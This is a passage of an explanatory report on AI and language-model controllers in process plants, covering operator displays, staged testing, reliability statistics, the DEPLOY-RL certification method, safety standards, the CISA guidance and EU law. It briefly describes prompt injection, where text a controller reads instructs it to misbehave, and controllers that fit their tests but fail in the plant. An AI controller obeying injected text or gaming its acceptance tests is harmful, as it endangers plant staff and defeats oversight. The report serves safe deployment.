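| Active mode | AI is writing the oxygen setpoint | The operator may think the AI is only advising |
| Current objective | Cutting fuel use at steady load | A deliberate move looks like a fault |
| Remaining margin | Steam 4°C below its limit, 8 minutes at the present rate | 564°C looks as comfortable as 558°C |
| Predicted effect | Oxygen at 2.4% in five minutes, carbon monoxide unchanged | Nobody can tell whether the move worked |
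| Doubtful sensors | Oxygen reading disagrees with air flow | A bad reading produces confident advice |
| Reason for fallback | Oxygen reading two minutes old, PI loop now controls the air | The operator may restart the AI with the same fault |

The margin should appear as time as well as degrees, because the operator has to compare it with how long a response takes. Both figures are wrong if the sensor is wrong, so any warning about a doubtful sensor should appear beside them. Bainbridge liked the suggestion of wiring the main readings directly to their displays, so that operators still have them if the computer screens fail. Because control loops can hide faults, she also wanted the automation to detect unusual movements. On a boiler, these would include a damper that is further open than normal for the load.

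DeepThermal marked its largest recommended changes in red, which can mislead operators because a small change near a limit may be riskier than a large one far from any limit. Colouring each change by how close it would bring the plant to a limit would direct attention better.

Abbas and colleagues used a sensible safeguard for uncertain advice. A second model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, calculated a range for each control setting. If the learning agent's exact value fell inside that range, the screen showed it. Otherwise, the screen showed only the procedure and the range. This lets the operator see when the agent's value isn't reliable, provided the two models don't rely on the same faulty reading.

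### Explanations and confidence

Many designers would add an explanation of why the AI chose an action. In the trial by Abbas and colleagues, people who found the AI easier to understand also had better situation awareness, and those who trusted it more reacted faster. But nobody assigned explanations at random, so more capable participants may have understood both the plant and the AI better. Faster reactions also help only when the AI's advice is right.

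A fair test would give some operators explanations and others none, then mix correct advice with errors. The useful measure is

discrimination = share of good advice accepted − share of bad advice accepted

| Hypothetical result | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Explanation that adds only confidence | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
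| Explanation that improves judgement | 95% | 20% | 75 points |

Operators in the last two rows might give equally glowing answers to a questionnaire. A trial with only correct advice wouldn't reveal the difference between them either, because both accept 95% of it.

In the AutoCAMS study, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened the readings that contradicted it, so listing those readings under the advice might help little. A prediction that the operator can compare with the plant seems more promising. If the advice says "Carbon monoxide should stay below 50 ppm", the operator can check this in five minutes and may find it false, however persuasive the reasoning sounded.

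### Language models in the control room

Large language models make this problem more pressing because they produce explanations easily. According to CISA, plants typically use predictive models in the layers that run the process, and language models in business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. A language model moved into the control room could do quite different jobs, such as finding a procedure, recommending an action or writing a setpoint.

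Finding a procedure is the easiest task to make safe, because the assistant can show the original page with its revision number and the operator can check that it applies to the right pump. A summary is riskier because it may leave out the one step the operator needs that day. The benefit may be modest. In the trial by Amazu and colleagues, moving from paper to on-screen procedures changed little, though the gain would probably be larger for searching ten thousand pages of manuals than for looking up a few short procedures.

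Recommending an action brings in automation bias. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, want to use language models for faults that the plant's programmed logic doesn't cover. Operators now handle these by piecing together alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and trends. In the proposed framework, the model drafts a recovery plan from plant documents, and a separate validator, either a set of logical rules or a simulation, checks every step before it reaches the equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise has agents base their plans on plant documents and test them before execution. (An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal.)

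A validator is a better check than a tired operator for any error its simulation can represent. It has no advantage if it uses the same biased sensor as the language model, or if the fault has changed the plant so that the simulation no longer matches it. Unforeseen faults, which these agents are meant to handle, are the most likely to cause such a mismatch.

These are research designs, and the formaldehyde trials remain the closest measured comparison with operators, although their AI wasn't a language model. In industry, an article in POWER describes how Siemens Energy and Aker BP are developing AI recommendations for Yggdrasil, a group of North Sea oil and gas platforms due to start production in 2027. Planners and operators on shore would receive alerts, ranked lists of actions and digital shift plans. The author, a vice president at Siemens Energy, reports no measured results and never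 mentions language models, but does warn that software that gives a slightly different answer each time is a risk in a process plant.

Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so a model can respond differently to the same fault. If a model gives a dangerous recovery step once in 50 attempts at a fault, a test that repeats the fault ten times has an 82% chance of missing the error. Tests therefore need to repeat each fault hundreds of times and cover many different faults.

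When a language model writes setpoints, people check them afterwards or not at all. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), one agent checks whether readings stay within bounds, another proposes moves such as setpoint changes, and a digital twin (a running simulation of the plant) tests them. If a move fails, the system prompts the model again. Rosenthal's distillation experiment also tested a language model's setpoints in simulation first, and that test made a large difference.

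*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that issue control commands in response to events, and reports that extra training made their commands correct more often and their reasoning more plausible. Only the improvement in correctness makes a plant safer. Plausible reasoning may make it harder for an operator to reject a wrong command.

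*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) explores using language models as the controllers themselves. It counts as an advantage that the models could take in new procedures, or even public web pages, without anyone rewriting the control algorithm. For a hazardous plant this is a drawback, because the controller's behaviour could change after testing. It also exposes the controller to prompt injection, an attack listed by CISA in which text the model reads contains instructions to misbehave.

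Response time limits all of these designs, and Vyas and colleagues list latency among the constraints on deployment. If each round of proposing and simulating takes 40 seconds and the validator rejects the first two plans, the agent finishes testing its third after two minutes. In the reactor with the 4°C margin, that leaves six minutes before the temperature reaches its limit. If the operator waits for the agent to fail and then needs seven minutes to find the cause, act and let the reactor respond, the temperature will reach the limit first.

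## What tests, standards and laws ask for before handover

Operators miss some of an AI controller's errors, and automatic shutdowns (trips) don't cover every hazard, so a plant needs evidence about the controller before letting it control equipment directly (closed-loop mode). Tests that carry no risk leave out part of the real plant, and realistic tests can cause damage, so it makes sense to run them in order of increasing risk and to write down beforehand which results would stop the project.

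CISA recommends the same general order. Operators should start on dedicated test equipment with rough simulations that are quick to repeat, then move to realistic setups with actual control hardware, and only then test on the production plant. The table splits the work into six stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Harm that the AI's permitted outputs could cause | Hazards nobody thinks of | A serious hazard has no protection independent of the AI |
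| Simulation with injected faults | Responses to failed sensors, stuck valves and crashes | Anything the simulator gets wrong | The AI causes a trip that the existing controller avoids |
| Replay of plant records | Responses to real noise, gaps and unusual days | How the plant would have reacted to the AI | The AI proposes a dangerous move or acts on readings marked as bad |
| Silent operation beside the existing controller | Late outputs, lost data, crashes | Effects of the AI's own actions | Outputs arrive too late, or the AI fails and no alarm or fallback signal follows |
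| Advisory use | How the real plant reacts to moves an operator accepts | Behaviour at full speed with nobody filtering it | Operators refuse advice on safety grounds, or predicted effects don't appear |
| Limited closed-loop use | How the AI and the plant affect each other | Rare events and untried plant states | The AI contributes to a demand on the SIS, or a handover fails |

The hazard analysis should cover every value the AI has permission to write, including those its designers never expect it to choose. An AI with ten setpoints has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest permitted values, and a simulator can run them all. These runs are a minimum, because the worst combination may include values between these limits.

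Simulating twenty faults in five plant states, each starting at ten different moments, takes 1,000 runs. The timing matters because a sensor reading that freezes in steady operation may do no harm, while the same failure halfway through a load change could leave a boiler short of air. Engineers should avoid testing only on the simulator used to train the AI, since its policy may depend on that simulator's errors. They should also run the same faults with the existing controller. If a pump failure trips the plant under both controllers, the AI hasn't added a demand on the safety system.

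Replay and silent operation use real data, but nobody carries out the AI's actions. Suppose a boiler runs at 3.0% oxygen and the AI would lower it to 2.0% in steps of 0.1 points every 30 seconds. In silent operation the oxygen stays at 3.0% after the first request, so the AI requests 2.9% again. After 30 days the log contains 86,400 harmless requests for 2.9% but doesn't show what the AI would do at 2.1%. To find out, engineers can start a simulator from the plant's current state and let the AI control the simulated plant for a few hours.

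How long silent operation should last depends on the events it has to cover. If a condition occurs at random once a month on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in t months is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which reaches 95% after three months. For a condition that occurs once a year on average, reaching 95% takes three years. Few owners will wait that long, so most have to cover yearly events with simulations, old records or deliberate tests.

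In the advisory stage, the advice that operators refuse is especially informative but easily lost. Simulating each refused move can help show whether the operator was right. If refusals aren't recorded, the AI gets credit for good results that were partly the operators' work. ENEOS kept its controller in this stage for six months.

The first closed-loop period might allow an oxygen setpoint between 2.8 and 3.2%, at steady load and on day shifts only, after a test of the fallback. The owner can then widen the range, the permitted load changes, the hours or another limit one at a time, so engineers know which change to suspect first if trouble follows. CISA also wants logs to record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so investigators could tell whether the AI or an operator made the last change before a trip.

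### What a clean record proves

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which this equals 0.05, so

95% upper bound on λ = ln 20 ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

In other words, a clean record rules out only failures that come, on average, more than three times in a period of that length.

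| Clean record | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 4 years | 35,040 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

The first row matches ENEOS's initial trial, and the third would roughly match its whole operating record if every hour counted. A single failure in four years would raise the bound to 4.74 ÷ 35,040, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ an hour.

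The last row matters because of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants. If a control system doesn't itself meet the standard, its owner may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about 0.09 a year. The Process Safety Leadership Group applied this limit to fuel tanks. An owner needs evidence to claim even that rate. An analyst whose only evidence is four years without a dangerous failure would have to allow for 0.75 a year, and would use that figure to calculate the demands on the SIS.

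Engineers can trust a PID loop without watching it for 34 years because the same PID rule runs in billions of loops and they can analyse how a given loop will respond. A policy trained for one column has neither advantage. Engineers can use the reliability record of the computer it runs on, but that record doesn't cover the policy's decisions.

The calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure, that they defined "failure" before the trial, and that the hours are comparable. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a boiler spends 100 hours a year in fast load changes, four years without a failure contain only 400 such hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate during them is 3 ÷ 400, or one failure every 133 hours. The trial gives no evidence about start-ups if the AI was off during them. Pooling the records of ten similar plants would cut the 34 years to about three and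 a half.

### After retraining or a change to the plant

Retraining produces a different controller, so the old version's operating hours no longer count as evidence about the new one. Luo and colleagues retrained the model every day in their chiller trials, so no version could run for more than 24 hours. Running that long without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one every eight hours. A clean record for such a system can support claims about the parts that stay fixed, which are the constraints, the fallback and the procedure for accepting or rejecting each new model.

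That procedure should rerun every stored fault simulation, replay every past incident, and run the old and new versions on the same records, sending large differences in their outputs to an engineer. The new version can then run alongside the old one without controlling the plant, and the old one stays available in case the new one performs poorly. The stored tests need new cases from time to time, because developers who keep choosing the version with the best score will otherwise end up with one that fits the tests but may not work as well in the plant.

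A plant change can invalidate the evidence even if the policy stays the same. After someone recalibrates an oxygen analyser, replay with corrected readings and a period of silent operation may be enough. A new burner changes how the flame behaves, so it calls for a new simulator and another hazard analysis. Raising the permitted throughput also means rechecking the trip settings.

CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment. An operator can do both if each update passes its tests before it reaches the plant, but this is hard with a controller that changes its own policy on the live process.

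### Certifying a controller by simulation

DEPLOY-RL, the framework from Jang and colleagues, is an attempt to reach a deployment decision with a statistical guarantee and without decades of operation. The owner first writes a "deployment contract". It specifies the mix of conditions the controller must handle (70% normal and 30% stressed in the study), the highest acceptable failure probability, here 5%, and a fallback controller. The program then simulates the trained controller with different amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift, and scores each run:

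score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time ÷ length of run)

A run that scores below 0.8 counts as a failure. The program concentrates its runs on conditions where the score is close to 0.8 or uncertain, and on those that are likely under the contract. A neural network converts the results into a risk estimate p between 0 and 1.

The network may underestimate the risk, so the method measures its errors on about 500 other controllers. Each one counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of fresh simulations drawn from the contract. For an unsafe controller the error is 1 − p, and for a safe one it is zero. The method takes q, the value that about 90% of these errors don't exceed, as a safety allowance:

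- If p + q is at most 0.05, deploy the controller.
- If p alone is above 0.05, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback.

With q = 0.02, for instance, an estimate of 0.01 leads to deployment and an estimate of 0.04 to abstention.

Jang and colleagues tested this in eight-hour runs on a proprietary simulation of a paper machine and in 48-hour runs on the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases and needed about 152 simulated runs per controller. When the team adjusted the methods to decide in 85% of cases, the gap narrowed, with unsafe shares of 4.8% and 7.2%. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4%.

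These are good results for a screening test, but its definition of "safe" is weak. A run could exceed its limits for almost 40% of the time and still score 0.8 if the violations were tiny and the process recovered at once. A plant would need to replace this score with one based on its own hazards. The fallback isn't automatically safe either. Robust MPC, the type of controller that takes over after an abstention, had an unsafe-approval rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

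The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It limits to 10% the chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved, counting every controller the method examines. If the method approved one in five, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the new controller is typical of the group used for calibration, which came from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds. A plant would normally submit the best performer of many, and Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the things that break this assumption.

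DEPLOY-RL depends on the contract matching the plant. Unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch in conditions, and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Continual recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%. None of the tests involved a real plant. Jang and colleagues advise checking the simulator's accuracy and using silent operation (also called shadow mode) before relying on an approval. A DEPLOY-RL approval would therefore belong at the simulation stage, as one reason to proceed to the next stage.

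### What the functional-safety standards leave open

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when a hazard arises. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems used for this purpose, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. For the upper three of its four safety levels, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

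An efficiency optimiser normally sits outside the safety instrumented system (SIS), which these standards regulate most strictly. A plant can therefore use an AI controller without certifying its neural network, provided that independent protection covers the hazards. But IEC 61511 contains no acceptance test for a learned policy. The owner still has to work out how often the AI will require the SIS to act, and the standard offers no substitute for the operating record that the AI lacks.

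ISO/IEC's newer *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) addresses AI directly and distinguishes three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A boiler with an AI optimiser and a separate low-water trip is an example of the second. As a technical report, the document offers methods and lists risk factors but sets no requirements.

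ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly address office IT systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

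### The guidance from nine security agencies

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main recommendations for a plant are:

- Check whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI.
- Limit active AI control without a human in the loop.
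- Keep a failsafe that returns every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and set the thresholds that trigger it.
- Don't use large language models to make safety decisions.
- Learn in which states the AI gives unreliable results, and log its inputs and outputs.
- Require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and report any sign that it can give improper advice or act wrongly. The plant should control whether AI features are on.
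- Train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing legal duties.

ENEOS and Google both run AI in closed-loop mode without a person approving each action, a practice the agencies want to limit but don't forbid. For AI that actively changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. A controller that runs alone within a narrow range and calls an operator when it reaches the limit could fit that description. Both companies kept a conventional fallback and let operators stop the AI, so they come closer to the recommendation on failsafes than to the one on human involvement.

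If a plant can afford only one of these safeguards, the fallback is probably the better choice. In the experiments, operators followed wrong advice often enough that an approval button can't replace automatic limits. A tested fallback also works at night and responds within seconds.

The recommendation on language models is firmer because they can invent plausible but false information. However, it can be hard to tell which decisions affect safety. Choosing a product purity for economic reasons may not look like a safety decision, but it is one if the chosen setpoint leaves a margin of 4°C where an operator needs 5°C. Plants that let a language model propose setpoints should therefore keep the margin calculation out of its control.

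### Whether an optimiser is a "safety component" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including rules on training data, technical documentation and human oversight. High-risk systems include those used as a "safety component" in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of gas, heating or electricity.

An efficiency optimiser usually isn't a safety component, but it can become one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, doesn't count systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation as safety components, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm DLA Piper, an AI that optimises industrial energy use may fall outside the definition if its failure only reduces efficiency, unlike an AI that detects overheating and triggers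 a shutdown.

For a boiler, the answer could depend on what the AI is allowed to control. If the distributed control system (DCS) keeps the oxygen setpoint between 2.8 and 3.2% whatever the AI requests, a failure probably wastes a little fuel. An AI that moves the air damper directly could leave the flame short of air. Its supplier might reply that an independent trip would cut the fuel before anyone was hurt.

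The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives that reply some support, because the Commission would take into account whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An owner who uses this argument to avoid the high-risk class is relying on the trip to cover what the AI can do, and so needs the same evidence of the trip's independence and coverage as in any other safety case. The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, and is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

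The European Commission also considers that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so adding an approval step wouldn't by itself take an AI out of the class. CISA, by contrast, treats active and advisory systems differently. Under the draft, the infrastructure rule applies only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. It can cover power generation, natural-gas treatment, district heating and data centres, but not chemical production, so a European plant like ENEOS's would fall outside it. The rule also excludes nuclear-specific systems, although it could cover electrical equipment at a nuclear power station.

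The duties for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028. Under the European Union's amendment, private operators of systems already in use by the relevant date take on the duties only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Plants that regularly retrain their controllers will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

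National safety rules can still apply to a controller outside the high-risk class. For example, HSE, Britain's safety regulator, cites a restriction on sharing devices between control and protection systems. The restriction concerns the shared devices, so it applies equally to a PID loop and a neural network. A boiler whose AI and low-water trip read the same level transmitter would breach it unless the owner could justify the arrangement.
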